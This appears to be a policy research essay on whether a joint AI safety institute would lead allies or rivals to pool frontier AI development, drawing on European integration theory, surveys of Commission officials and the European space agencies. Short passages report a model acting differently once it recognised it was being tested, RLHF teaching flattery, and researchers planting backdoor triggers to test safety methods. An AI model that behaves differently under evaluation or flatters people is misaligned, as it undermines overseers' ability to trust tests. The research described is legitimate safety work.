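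Interest groups such as AI companies, unions and scientific societies can lobby freely in most allied countries, but they might not lobby for pooled development. The steel firms of the 1950s stayed in business and gained a larger market, but under Forethought's plan, a frontier company without a contract from the pooled project would lose its main business. Frontier companies might therefore oppose pooled development even if they want common tests, which would save them from repeating the same evaluation in ten countries. Universities and smaller firms that lack computing power have more to gain from pooling, but they usually have less influence as lobbyists.

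Even this mixed pressure would be missing between the United States and China. Börzel and Risse note that domestic groups are unlikely to form and mobilise for common institutions where the state is authoritarian and controls the economy. An American company that allied with a Chinese one to press both governments for joint development would also invite suspicion in Washington.

The Network has no secretariat with its own powers. Allies could create one, with a budget and the right to propose new work, but it would still need the backing of at least one powerful government to get its proposals adopted. In a body with two members, a secretariat would have much less room to act, since it could never assemble a majority to isolate a reluctant government. It could offer packages of concessions, but either government could block any of them, and each would probably suspect staff from the other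 of spying.

Because NATO handled their defence, the six founding members of the European Coal and Steel Community could treat coal and steel largely as economic questions. The United States still protects its allies in Europe and Asia from attack, but frontier AI is itself a military technology, so an alliance does not remove security concerns from AI policy as NATO removed them from steel policy. These concerns are weaker among allies, who fear each other less. The United States and China are each other's chief security worry, and anything one shared about making AI systems work better could help the other's armed forces.

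Rivals do better than allies on one further condition, the balance of power. Haas and colleagues found that members of an organisation rarely work well together when they differ greatly in power and development. The United States would dominate an institute of allies, while China is much nearer to being its equal. This makes a fair bargain easier to imagine, but it does not create any of the pressures that would move the two countries from safety research to joint development. If they ever pooled their development, it would probably be through a direct deal between governments, as Goldstein and Salib propose, and not through an institute's gradual growth.

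### The intergovernmentalist objection

Intergovernmentalists think that European integration always worked through deals between governments. Stanley Hoffmann, the best known early critic of spillover theory, argued that governments would accept common institutions in technical matters but resist them in matters vital to the nation. In a passage Hansen quotes, he compared integration to stripping the leaves from an artichoke, with governments becoming more alert as it gets closer to the heart. He also did not believe that package deals could overcome this resistance, since he held that gains elsewhere do not compensate for losses on vital issues (quoted in iDebate's *Neo-functionalism explains the integration of the European Union*).

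Haas replied in 1970, drawing on the political scientist Karl Kaiser, that no issue is vital by nature. Governments decide what they regard as vital, and they change their minds. This is a fair answer, but governments can also come to see an issue as vital when they didn't before. Testing AI models began as a technical matter for standards agencies, and by 2026 the US government was treating a British institute's access to American models as something to control. An institute's existing work could become harder because its members had come to see that work as a matter of national security.

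Events outside an organisation can also determine how it develops. Hoffmann expected external pressure to divide Europeans, since each country would respond differently. Schmitter points to a case where it brought them together, when Europeans began to cooperate on monetary policy after the United States took the dollar off the gold standard in 1971. A serious AI accident could either divide or unite the members of a safety institute.

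The later version of the objection, by Andrew Moravcsik, breaks integration into three stages. Each government first sets its goals according to its country's economic interests. Governments then bargain, and those that need a deal least get the best terms. Finally, they give authority to common institutions to make sure everyone keeps the agreement. Moravcsik does not need ambitious officials or spillover to explain any of this.

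Goldstein and Salib's case for a joint laboratory is similar, because it depends on making governments' promises credible. On this view, a safety institute would contribute little unless it changed what governments wanted or made their promises easier to check. It could do the latter by, for instance, developing ways to verify how much computing power each side was using, even if officials kept their loyalties and lobbies their positions.

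Schmitter thinks Moravcsik's theory is closer to his own than Moravcsik admits. Firms that operate in several countries lobby several governments, so the "national" interests that governments negotiate for are partly products of integration. Schmitter says that if Moravcsik granted this, the two theories would be almost indistinguishable. Neofunctionalists also made concessions, since their original theory did little to explain why governments wanted different things. The two sides still disagree about whether common institutions change what governments want before the next negotiation. For AI, evidence that governments or companies asked for more cooperation because of an institute's work would support Schmitter. Moravcsik's account would be enough if they asked for more only when rivals advanced or an accident frightened them.

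### The postfunctionalist objection

Haas and Lindberg could leave the public out of their theory because in the 1950s and 1960s it mostly did not object to integration. Schmitter describes the process as close to a conspiracy to integrate as far as possible without involving voters or party politicians. He had expected integration to become controversial eventually, and thought the controversy would draw in wider groups and lead them to look to the new centre. Controversy came late and did more to hinder integration than to help it.

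Postfunctionalists, led by Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks, put public opinion and identity at the centre of their account of integration. Börzel and Risse, who build on their work, argue that practical needs create demand for common institutions but do not guarantee that those institutions will be set up. Leaders also have to persuade citizens that they belong to the same community. These practical needs may concern security or the survival of governments as much as trade.

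The evidence is a comparison of world regions in 2010. If trade drove integration, regions that traded a lot internally should have had the strongest common institutions. Europe fit this pattern, but North America and East Asia traded heavily within their regions and had weak institutions, while Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa had fairly strong institutions and little internal trade. Trade within a region is only a rough measure of how much countries depend on each other, and official figures miss informal African trade, but the comparison still shows that functional pressure alone does not produce common authority.

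Neofunctionalists answered by adding the public to their theory. Niemann's revised version includes attachment to sovereignty and domestic constraints as forces that can halt or reverse integration. Schmitter proposed that when controversy threatens governments' hold on office, they will still prefer to expand common tasks, but will spread the new powers among several institutions. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union fits that prediction poorly. Asked whether spillover will happen, Schmitter now answers that it depends, and Moravcsik complained that such revisions left the theory too vague to guide research.

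A joint safety institute could probably do its work for years without much public attention, as the Coal and Steel Community did. Pooled development would attract attention, because companies facing closure would make sure voters knew that their government was giving foreign states a share in its most powerful technology. Fear of AI might lead some voters to support the project, especially if they trusted the other members more than they trusted the companies. That trust is much easier to imagine between Britain and Canada than between the United States and China.

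## Whether AI safety research creates a need for joint development

A joint AI safety institute would lead to pooled development by functional spillover if its members found that they needed to build frontier models in order to study safety. The argument that safety research creates such a need has four premises:

1. Useful safety research needs frontier models.
2. The companies that own those models will not give a joint institute enough access to them.
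3. Building its own models then becomes the institute's cheapest remedy.
4. The member states will agree to pay.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If each had a 60% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 13%. If any of them is false, governments could still pool their AI development, but for reasons other than the institute's research needs.

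### Which research needs frontier models

Some problems show up only in the most capable models. Recent models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and they behave differently as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo no longer considered its tests reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Researchers who had only older models might have missed the problem. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them, so an institute that waits for the release starts studying them late.

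Much other research doesn't need frontier models. Researchers can plant a flaw in a small model, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and check whether a safety method finds it. Writing standards for reporting accidents requires no model. For work that needs a fairly capable model, an institute can download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* puts these models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability in question.

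How much that delay matters depends on the research. In December 2025 the British government reported that the length of some hacking tasks AI systems could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). At that rate, a model three months behind the best one could complete tasks about three quarters as long, and a model twelve months behind could complete tasks about a third as long. Faster progress would widen the gap. The gap would matter a lot to an institute studying AI-assisted hacking, but very little to one studying how to make test results comparable.

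The first premise is therefore true of only part of the field, and governments can choose which part an institute works on. The International Network ran its first joint test on a model anyone could download and has since concentrated on evaluation methods. An institute without access to frontier models can scale back its aims instead of seeking new powers, and the result would be encapsulation rather than spillover.

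### Who refuses access

Companies have given national institutes more access than the second premise suggests. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

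Britain's AI Security Institute has done useful safety research on the same basis. Over two years it tested companies' models and helped the companies improve their safeguards. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The institute did not need to build a model to learn this, or to learn that its testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

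Access became less secure in 2026, and Washington was at least partly responsible. By late September the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic left the British institute out of pre-release testing for the first time when it launched Mythos 5.1 in September. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

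It is unclear how much of this was Anthropic's own choice. The White House's request later that month, which the administration reportedly withdrew, was openly about nationality. An unnamed American official defended the request on the grounds that the developers were American companies, and said the United States did the same with every new frontier model (Mint, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

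A joint institute would have staff from many countries, so a rule against foreign access would affect it more than it would affect a national body. Microsoft agreed in May to let the American and British institutes test its models, but for the wider Network it plans to share priorities and testing methods, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*.

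The second premise is most likely true when the United States distrusts foreign testers. But a US government that will not let its allies test American models is unlikely to build models with them. The functional argument is therefore strongest for countries that would build models together without the United States.

Even those countries have cheaper options. Britain responded to the September restrictions by negotiating. In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited conversations with the US government for the access, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. One dispute that lasted a few weeks is limited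 evidence, but it suggests that governments will negotiate for access before they consider building models.

Better security could also make companies more willing to give evaluators access. An evaluator could test a model in a protected computing environment without being able to copy its weights, and the company could not see which tests the evaluator ran. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes this as possible in principle, though engineers still have to build efficient versions and companies have to adopt them.

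### The price of building

An institute's own model would solve only part of the access problem. It would be useful for research on training, because the institute could choose the training data, save copies of the model at each stage, and watch a dangerous ability develop, which companies rarely let outsiders do. But testing that model would not show whether OpenAI's or Google's models were safe.

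The model would also have to be better than the open-weight models an institute can download for free. If those are at most a year behind the frontier, an institute whose own model was also a year behind would have spent a lot for little extra capability, and would have to spend it again for each new generation.

Public figures for the cost of individual training runs are scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* refers in passing to systems "costing billions of dollars", and estimates that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the annual output of one of the world's thirty largest economies. The European institution that the Centre for Future Generations proposes would cost tens of billions of euros and might still not reach the frontier for some years. Negotiation, open-weight models, secure testing and a law requiring companies to give access would all cost far less, so joint development would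 be the cheapest remedy only if all of these failed.

The fourth premise has some support from history. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) observes that rivals pool resources when a technology is too expensive for any one of them to develop alone, and gives the International Space Station and the ITER fusion project as examples. The United States and China do not face this problem in AI, since companies in both countries already build advanced models, but countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan might.

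These countries might also pay for a shared model to depend less on American companies. But a government could want independence for commercial or military reasons even without a safety institute. If independence were the main reason for a pooled project, the institute would have been a stepping stone only if it had made the dependence more obvious or the project easier to run.

### Capability externalities

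A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do that comes as a by-product of safety research. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers from a model. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the second.

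Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can teach a model to be honest or to refuse to help with crimes, behaviors that are hard to define in a set of rules. It also teaches the model to follow ordinary instructions and answer clearly, which makes it more useful and easier to sell. The safety gain is limited because a model that learns to win people's approval can also learn to flatter them.

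Research on supervising very capable AI has a similar side effect. RLHF works badly when people cannot tell which answer is better. Researchers hope to overcome this with "scalable oversight", for example by having two AI systems debate in front of a weaker judge. But if a method gives good feedback on tasks people can't judge, developers could also use it to train stronger systems for those tasks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* therefore warns that scalable oversight could increase risk if developers use it to make AI more capable than people can monitor.

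Safety research can also make AI more capable, which could either encourage or discourage pooled development. If an institute run by allies invented a better training method, it would have to decide who could use it. A country without frontier companies might object to paying for research that mainly helped American ones, and ask for a share in the resulting models. This would create some pressure towards joint development. Rivals would be more likely to avoid the research, since each would worry about strengthening the other.

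### What rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues examined which areas of safety research rivals could share at acceptable risk, using the United States and China as their main example. Their researchers already work together. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Governments cooperate much less, and they have four risks to consider:

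- **Advancing AI everywhere.** The research could make AI systems more capable, including in dangerous ways.
- **Helping a rival catch up.** A leading country could lose some of its advantage by sharing results, expertise or computers.
- **Revealing other secrets.** Two countries that studied how AI might attack digital infrastructure could have to disclose weaknesses in their own.
- **Creating opportunities for harm.** A partner could hide a backdoor in jointly written software, or misuse shared computers.

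They then assessed four research areas against these risks. Verification means checking claims about AI systems or the computers that run them. Protocols are agreed procedures and standards. Infrastructure includes the software and computers researchers use, and evaluation means measuring what models can do and how safe they are.

| Area | Advancing AI everywhere | Helping a rival catch up | Revealing other secrets | Creating opportunities for harm |
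|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if it checks only what both sides already know | Possible, for example about chips or data-centre security | Possible through hidden backdoors |
| Protocols | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little direct risk, though states may bend standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, but perhaps a small effect | Possible, but partners could see it happening | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
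| Evaluation | Unlikely directly | Possible if partners share ways to draw out a model's full ability | Depends on the subject, with hacking a sensitive one | Low for shared test questions, higher for joint testing |

Verification is well suited to cooperation because it can confirm a claim without revealing much else. Checking a company's claim that it trained a model on a particular dataset, for example, need not reveal anything new, whereas finding out what data it used would. Similarly, the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over members' territory, but the aircraft could carry only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, so each side knew in advance how much the other could see.

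Protocols are well suited to cooperation between rivals because they mostly record what everyone already knows. Rivals could agree on a definition of an AI incident or on what a company's safety plan should contain. They could also set standards for protecting model weights without showing each other the weights or their own security systems.

Evaluation is harder to share because a good test has to draw out everything a model can do. Testers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some models. A technique that a country shares to help with a safety test could also improve its rival's AI.

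Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the less challenging areas for cooperation. They didn't measure the risks or compare the benefits of each area, and they don't advise against cooperating on the other two. Their case is stronger for protocols than for verification, because inspectors could learn secrets in a data centre and a country could use a hidden flaw to fake compliance. They suggest countries develop the tools openly and pay people to find flaws, but methods for verifying AI computing are at an early stage.

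### Where verification research leads

The areas that rivals can share most safely may also be the ones least likely to lead them to build models together, though this is an inference from Bucknall and colleagues' assessment, not a claim they make. Verification and protocols are fairly safe to share partly because they involve little work on making models more capable. For the same reason, researchers in these areas seldom need a frontier model of their own. Evaluation creates more demand for access to models, and shared infrastructure comes closest to joint development.

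Bucknall and colleagues discuss an international research cluster, a large set of computers that several countries would share for safety research. Some safety experiments need more computing power than universities can afford. If the cluster were large enough, the countries could later use it to train models, so it would give them the physical means for pooled development. But it falls under infrastructure, one of the two areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rivals to cooperate on.

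Verification could still help a pooled project. Members of Forethought's coalition would want to check that the others had stopped training their own frontier models. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would need a way to check that each country received its share of computing power.

But the same verification tools could make AI safer while making a pooled project less necessary, and therefore less likely. Goldstein and Salib want a joint laboratory because the United States and China cannot rely on each other's promises. If each could detect the other's large training runs, they might trust a limit on separate programmes without merging their laboratories. They would then need to agree on the limit and the checks, but not on who owned the models or ran the project.

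During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verifying nuclear tests, and their Joint Verification Experiment helped advance arms control. The agreements limited each country's own weapons but did not lead them to build weapons together. The comparison with AI is imperfect, since neither country had a civilian reason to share a bomb, whereas a joint AI project could offer participating countries medical and economic benefits.

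*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) provides some support for the inference. It came out of a conference in April 2025 with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua University, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who took part as individuals. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper were among the coordinators of the writing. The document identifies "areas of mutual interest", in which competitors would benefit from sharing research or information, much as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. They include:

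- some methods of verification;
- standards for managing risk, and assessments of how well companies' safety plans work;
- evaluations of risk, and thresholds at which a risk requires action;
- some research on dangerous capabilities, such as warnings that a new system could help criminals;
- shared records of serious AI incidents.

None of these requires countries to build a frontier model together. Most involve measuring risks, setting rules or exchanging warnings. The document notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. It also describes features in computer chips that could check compliance with international agreements or block unauthorised computing jobs. These features would work as well for limits on separate programmes as for a pooled project.

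This is weaker support than two independent studies would provide, because *The Singapore Consensus* cites Bucknall and colleagues for its idea of mutual interest, and several people, including Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, contributed to both. The participants were also mostly scientists, who may be more willing to cooperate than their governments.

The 2026 edition adds a possible exception. Like its predecessor, it treats verification through computer chips as a mutual interest, but it also calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international problem. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them and remove many of the safeguards. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is currently the safeguard that is hardest to remove. Testing it requires training models, so a joint institute that took up the problem would gain training experience even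 if its members included rivals. Small models might be enough for many of the experiments, and the institute could stop well short of the frontier.

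## Whether working together changes officials' loyalties

Haas and Lindberg both expected joint work to change the outlook of the people who did it. For a joint AI safety institute, the claim has four steps. Staff from several countries work together, and their loyalties shift towards the joint body or towards cooperation in general. They then go home and take the new outlook into their ministries, and their governments become more willing to pool AI development.

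Political scientists have studied the second step most closely, mainly in the European Commission, and have some evidence on the fourth. Surveys of serving officials provide little evidence on the third, because they don't follow people who leave.

### How much contact there is

The International Network provides little of the contact that the first step needs. Its researchers stay in their own national offices, so most of them see foreign colleagues only on calls and at occasional meetings. An institute with its own building and teams from several countries would provide far more. Taninchev (2015), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Interaction, and Member State Interest Convergence*, argues that organisations bring states' interests closer together when they give individuals from different states more chances to persuade one another.

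Persuasion is only one way contact might change people. Checkel (2005), in *International Institutions and Socialization in Europe*, considers three mechanisms. In strategic calculation, people go along with the group for the rewards. In role playing, they behave as their post seems to require, without thinking much about it. In normative suasion, their colleagues' arguments convince them. An official who goes along only for the rewards has no reason to continue once they stop.

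### Surveys of the European Commission

Conditions at the Commission strongly favour a change in loyalties, because it selects its own permanent staff and its rules forbid them to take instructions from any government. If working there doesn't change people's loyalties, working at a smaller and weaker body probably won't either.

*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) uses surveys of the European Commission's most senior permanent officials. Hooghe received replies from 105 of 204 officials in 1996 and 93 of 230 in 2002. She scored each official's support for common institutions from 1 (weakest) to 7 (strongest), based on two questions about whether member states or common institutions should be at the centre of the EU. She then compared officials with different lengths of service, controlling for nationality, party ideology and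 earlier careers.

Each extra year in the Commission was associated with a rise of 0.014 points, too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, an official would need about 71 years to move up one point.

Officials' home countries mattered much more. The best predictor of support was whether an official came from a federal country such as Germany or Belgium, where people are used to several levels of government sharing power. When Hooghe held other factors at their averages, officials from the most centralised countries scored about 3.8 and those from the most federal about 5.7. Each year an official had spent in a national civil service before joining was associated with a score 0.031 points lower, though this estimate is also imprecise.

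Officials who joined before they turned 30 were an exception. Among these 78, each year of service was associated with a rise of 0.077 points, so a neutral recruit would move up one point in about thirteen years. People with little earlier experience probably have fewer settled views to change. A safety institute that hired researchers straight from university might therefore change its staff's loyalties more than one that borrowed experienced officials.

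Hooghe found that career interests mattered most on questions that affected officials' own prospects, such as whether the Commission should promote people on merit or reserve senior posts for particular nationalities. Officials' views on this question depended much more on what they stood to gain than on how long they had served.

### People who already favour cooperation

Commission officials are more pro-European than national elites or the public. In the 2002 survey, their average support for making decisions at the European level across thirteen policy areas was 65%, compared with 56% among national elites and 53% among the public in earlier surveys. About 43% of the public identified only with their own nation, but none of the officials did.

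These differences don't show that the job changed anyone's views, because people who already like European integration are more likely to apply (self-selection). Suppose that 30% of the officials in a ministry favour pooled AI development, but 60% of those who move to a joint institute do. A survey would find twice as much support at the institute as in the ministry, even if nobody had changed their mind.

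Self-selection could even make pooling less likely. If 300 of the ministry's 1,000 officials support pooling, and 100 officials, 60 of them supporters, leave for permanent posts at the institute, support in the ministry falls from 30% to about 27%. Supporters would then be concentrated in the institute, with fewer left in the government that has to approve pooling. Secondments avoid most of this loss if the officials return.

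Hooghe asked officials why they had joined. About a quarter mentioned European integration as an ideal, 39% mentioned their careers, and 21% mentioned connections at home, such as a request from their government to apply. She concludes that only a minority self-selected because they believed in integration. But someone who joins for a better career may still be more open to integration than someone who would never consider applying. A better test would compare people who joined with those who applied and failed or chose not to apply, but Hooghe had no such data.

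Comparing long-serving officials with recent recruits has problems too. If people who dislike the Commission's aims tend to leave, those who stay will look more committed even if their views never changed. Different generations may also have joined for different reasons. One older Dutch official told Hooghe that his generation would have done anything to avoid a third world war.

### Following the same officials over time

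*Values, Beliefs and Origins* (Connolly, 2015) describes a consensus, formed in the early 2000s, that working for an EU institution has little effect on people's values. Connolly and three colleagues later tested this in *Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2018), which compared the answers that the same Commission policy staff gave to surveys in 2008 and 2014.

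The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers matched respondents across them by age, sex, nationality, education, department and year of joining, and found 165 people who appeared in both. They measured support for European authority on a five-point scale. One of the two questions asked whether the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership, should become the government of the EU.

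Most people's views changed little in the five and a half years between the surveys. The researchers then used a natural experiment. In 2010 and 2011 the leadership had reorganised several departments, for example by splitting energy from transport, and had given most staff little say. Average support for European authority rose by 0.161 points in departments that were not reorganised and fell by 0.163 in those that were. The gap of 0.324 points is statistically significant, although neither change is significant on its own at the usual level. Routine changes of leadership, which staff expected, made no clear difference.

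Murdoch and colleagues conclude that the Commission shapes its officials' values, and that sudden changes at work can interrupt or reverse the process. They compare each person with their earlier self, so the result cannot be explained by who applied for the job. But the evidence comes mainly from how staff responded to the splits, which many regarded as hostile. The survey asked whether the leaders who had imposed the splits should govern Europe, so some staff may have lost faith in those leaders without becoming any less attached to European cooperation.

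The effect of reorganisation was strongest among women and people who had joined after the age of 30. The matched group included only about 40 women, of whom perhaps ten worked in reorganised departments, so the finding about women is fragile. Disgruntled staff may also have been keener to answer the second survey, which would exaggerate the effect, as the researchers acknowledge. Their method also leaves out anyone who had changed departments or left the Commission.

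The studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. Even among staff whose departments were not reorganised, support for European authority rose by only about 0.03 points a year on a five-point scale. Both studies suggest that joint work changes most people's loyalties slowly, if at all. A stable organisation also seems to matter for a safety institute. The International Network's changes of name and agenda may have had little effect on its staff's loyalties, because they work for national offices.

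### What officials take home

Checkel distinguishes two types of socialisation. In Type I, a person adds new beliefs to their earlier values and holds them only while they belong to the group. In Type II, the person adopts the beliefs as their own. Murdoch and colleagues think their results probably reflect Type I, because a survey of people still in the job cannot show whether they would keep their new views after leaving.

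If the change is only Type I, it won't lead to pooled development, because it won't last after officials go home. They might defend common testing standards while working at the institute, then adopt their ministry's view of foreign access to models within a few months of returning.

Returning officials could still be useful to a pooled project because they would know how the institute's secure computers worked, which foreign colleagues were competent, and what had gone wrong in earlier joint work. A government that had decided to pool AI development could use this knowledge whatever its officials felt about the institute. But the knowledge would help more with running a pooled project than with persuading a reluctant minister to start one.

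### Whether governments follow

The last step requires governments to change what they want. *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence* (Bearce and Bondanella, 2007) tests whether belonging to the same international organisations makes states' interests more alike. It studies pairs of states over time, comparing the similarity of each pair's interests with the organisations both had joined.

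States that belonged to the same structured organisations, roughly those with permanent bodies and formal procedures, became more alike. The effect appeared in both worldwide and regional samples, and it seemed to be a slow process rather than a quick response to new information. Unstructured organisations had no effect, which is discouraging for a loose forum like the International Network.

The effect also weakened as the difference in power between two states grew. The United States would dominate an institute of allies, so shared membership might do more to align Britain with Japan than to align either with the United States.

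The study found a pattern among states but did not observe officials. The pattern is consistent with officials changing their minds and then influencing their governments. It could also arise because states that are already growing closer join the same organisations, or because powerful members reward others for agreeing with them.

Measuring what a state wants is also difficult. Researchers usually infer it from votes at the United Nations. Hanania (2018) describes a standard score, based on alliances as well as votes, that runs from −1 for two countries as far apart as possible to 1 for perfect alignment. But governments can vote together because of aid, pressure or an agreed common position. Diplomats at the UN interviewed for *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Have a Socialization Effect on Member State Preferences?* (Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin, 2022) said that EU members coordinated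 their votes on almost every issue and pressed reluctant members to conform.

Chelotti and colleagues therefore studied the speeches that governments give at the UN every September. EU members do not coordinate these speeches, and one German diplomat called them the most sovereign thing a country does at the UN. The researchers used software that compares word frequencies to place each country's speech on two scales, one between the EU's speech and Russia's, and the other between the EU's and the United States'.

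Chelotti and colleagues then looked at when countries moved towards the EU. If countries were only trying to gain membership, they should have moved most during the accession talks and drifted back after joining. If contact with other members changed what they wanted, they should have moved most after joining and not drifted back. They found that countries moved closer to the EU as members, even after allowing for the incentives to join, with no sign of drifting back. Countries that joined in 2004 also talked more about subjects associated with EU foreign policy.

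This is better evidence of a real change in governments' outlook than shared votes, but it comes from the EU, which demands more of its members than any other international organisation. Membership brings common laws, money and a single market, and foreign policy alone involves 30 to 40 working groups and monthly meetings of ministers. These ministers and diplomats make or advise on policy, whereas a safety institute would mainly employ engineers and scientists. It is also much easier for a government to sound more like its partners in a speech than to give up its own frontier AI projects.

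### Staffing a safety institute

Governments could staff a joint institute with permanent employees or with seconded national experts, who are officials a government lends for a fixed period and usually keeps paying. Hooghe surveyed permanent staff, as did Murdoch and colleagues, so applying their results to secondees requires some guesswork. Secondees know when they will leave and usually have a job to return to, so joint work probably changes their loyalties less per year.

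Suppose an institute has 200 posts and runs for ten years. If it fills them with people on two-year secondments, 1,000 people will work there, and if half return to government, 500 officials will have worked at the institute. If the posts are permanent and nobody leaves early, only 200 people will work there, and 100 will go into government if half do so at the end of the decade.

The table adds Hooghe's average rise of 0.014 points a year, assuming that the rise is real and that people keep their new views after they leave.

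| | Two-year secondments | Permanent posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who pass through in ten years | 1,000 | 200 |
| People who go into government, if half do | 500 | 100 |
| When they go | 100 every two years | All at the end |
| Average change in each person's support | 0.028 points | 0.14 points |
| Total change among those who go into government | 14 points | 14 points |

The totals are equal because each arrangement provides the same 2,000 years of work, and people who go into government work half of those years. Secondments change many people slightly, while permanent posts change fewer people by more, though still not by much. If the institute hired only people under 30 and they changed at the faster rate that Hooghe found for young recruits, both totals would be 77 points. If people lost their new views on leaving, both would be zero.

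Secondments would have more effect if people's views changed mainly at the start, since every new group would go through that early period. Hooghe looked for this pattern and found that support rose at roughly the same rate however long people had served. New officials told her they spent their first months working out how the organisation functioned.

Secondments have a clearer advantage in timing. Four years after the institute opened, 200 of its former staff would already be in government, compared with none under the permanent arrangement. If a serious accident then made ministers interested in pooling, each ministry would have people who knew how joint work ran in practice. But the institute would need to find 1,000 qualified people instead of 200, and some countries might not have enough to spare. The total would be lower if some people came back for a second term.

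Secondees whose governments pay them and decide their promotions have good reason to please their superiors at home. Hooghe's finding about careers suggests that this would matter most when the institute's interests conflicted with their country's, for example over whether to publish a result that embarrassed a national company. An institute with its own payroll would weaken this incentive, but its staff would also be less likely to return home and so might have less influence over their governments.

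Many of an institute's researchers could earn more at a private AI laboratory than in a ministry, so some may not return to government. If only a fifth of the 1,000 secondees went back, that would be 200 people instead of 500. Those who joined companies might help the institute gain access to models, since they would know its security arrangements and the people who ran its tests. But they would be unlikely to advocate pooled development if it threatened their employer's business.

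Staff who work with unreleased models would probably need security clearance from their own governments, and vetting could limit both how much joint work changes their loyalties and how much influence they have at home afterwards. To protect its secrets, a government would tend to choose people with few foreign ties and firm national loyalties, who are probably the least likely to change. It might also keep them apart from foreign colleagues in the most sensitive work, as Washington in effect did with Anthropic's latest models. Officials who came home visibly attached to the institute might find it harder to keep their clearance, and so lose any say in decisions about frontier AI.

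Vetting would be a much bigger obstacle in an institute run by the United States and China. Each government would have reason to treat a returning official's friendships with the other side as a security risk, and officials who expected this would avoid making them.

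## From ESRO and ELDO to the European Space Agency

Joint work seems to change officials' loyalties slowly, if at all, but a research body could help joint development in other ways. Western Europe's space programme is the closest precedent. In 1962 governments there signed conventions for the European Space Research Organisation (ESRO), which would build scientific satellites, and the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), which would build a rocket to launch satellites. The European Space Agency (ESA) replaced both in 1975.

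Because ESRO and ELDO started together, the case cannot show whether a research body leads governments to begin joint development, only what one contributed after joint development had failed.

### Two organisations with different designs

ELDO began as a way to reuse Blue Streak, a missile that Britain cancelled as a weapon in April 1960 after spending about £65 million on it. A purely British satellite launcher would have cost about £110 million. De Maria (1993), in *The history of ELDO*, describes what the main partners hoped to gain. Britain wanted to save its rocket industry and improve its chances of entering the Common Market. France wanted prestige and knowledge it could use for its nuclear missiles. West Germany, which a 1954 treaty had barred from building its own rockets, wanted to learn the technology.

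ELDO's members divided the work on the Europa rocket by country. Britain supplied Blue Streak as the first stage, France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy built the test satellites, Belgium the ground guidance stations and the Netherlands the radio links for flight data, while Australia provided the launch site. Each government could place contracts with its own firms and charge them to ELDO, but the secretariat could place contracts only with the consent of the government concerned. The members had not agreed on any definite missions for the rocket.

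The director general of ESRO had more authority and could place contracts without going through governments. ESRO's staff could not take instructions from their home countries. The members had to agree unanimously on a spending ceiling for each three-year period, but a two-thirds majority could then approve each yearly budget (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency*).

| | ESRO | ELDO |
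|---|---|---|
| Members | Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, West Germany | Australia, Belgium, France, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, West Germany |
| Task | Scientific satellites, and small rockets that carry instruments briefly into space | The Europa rocket |
| Who placed the contracts | Mostly ESRO | Mostly the member governments |
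| Who paid | Members, in proportion to national income | Members, in negotiated shares, with Britain paying almost 39% |
| Results by the end of 1971 | Working satellites, on American rockets | No satellite in orbit |

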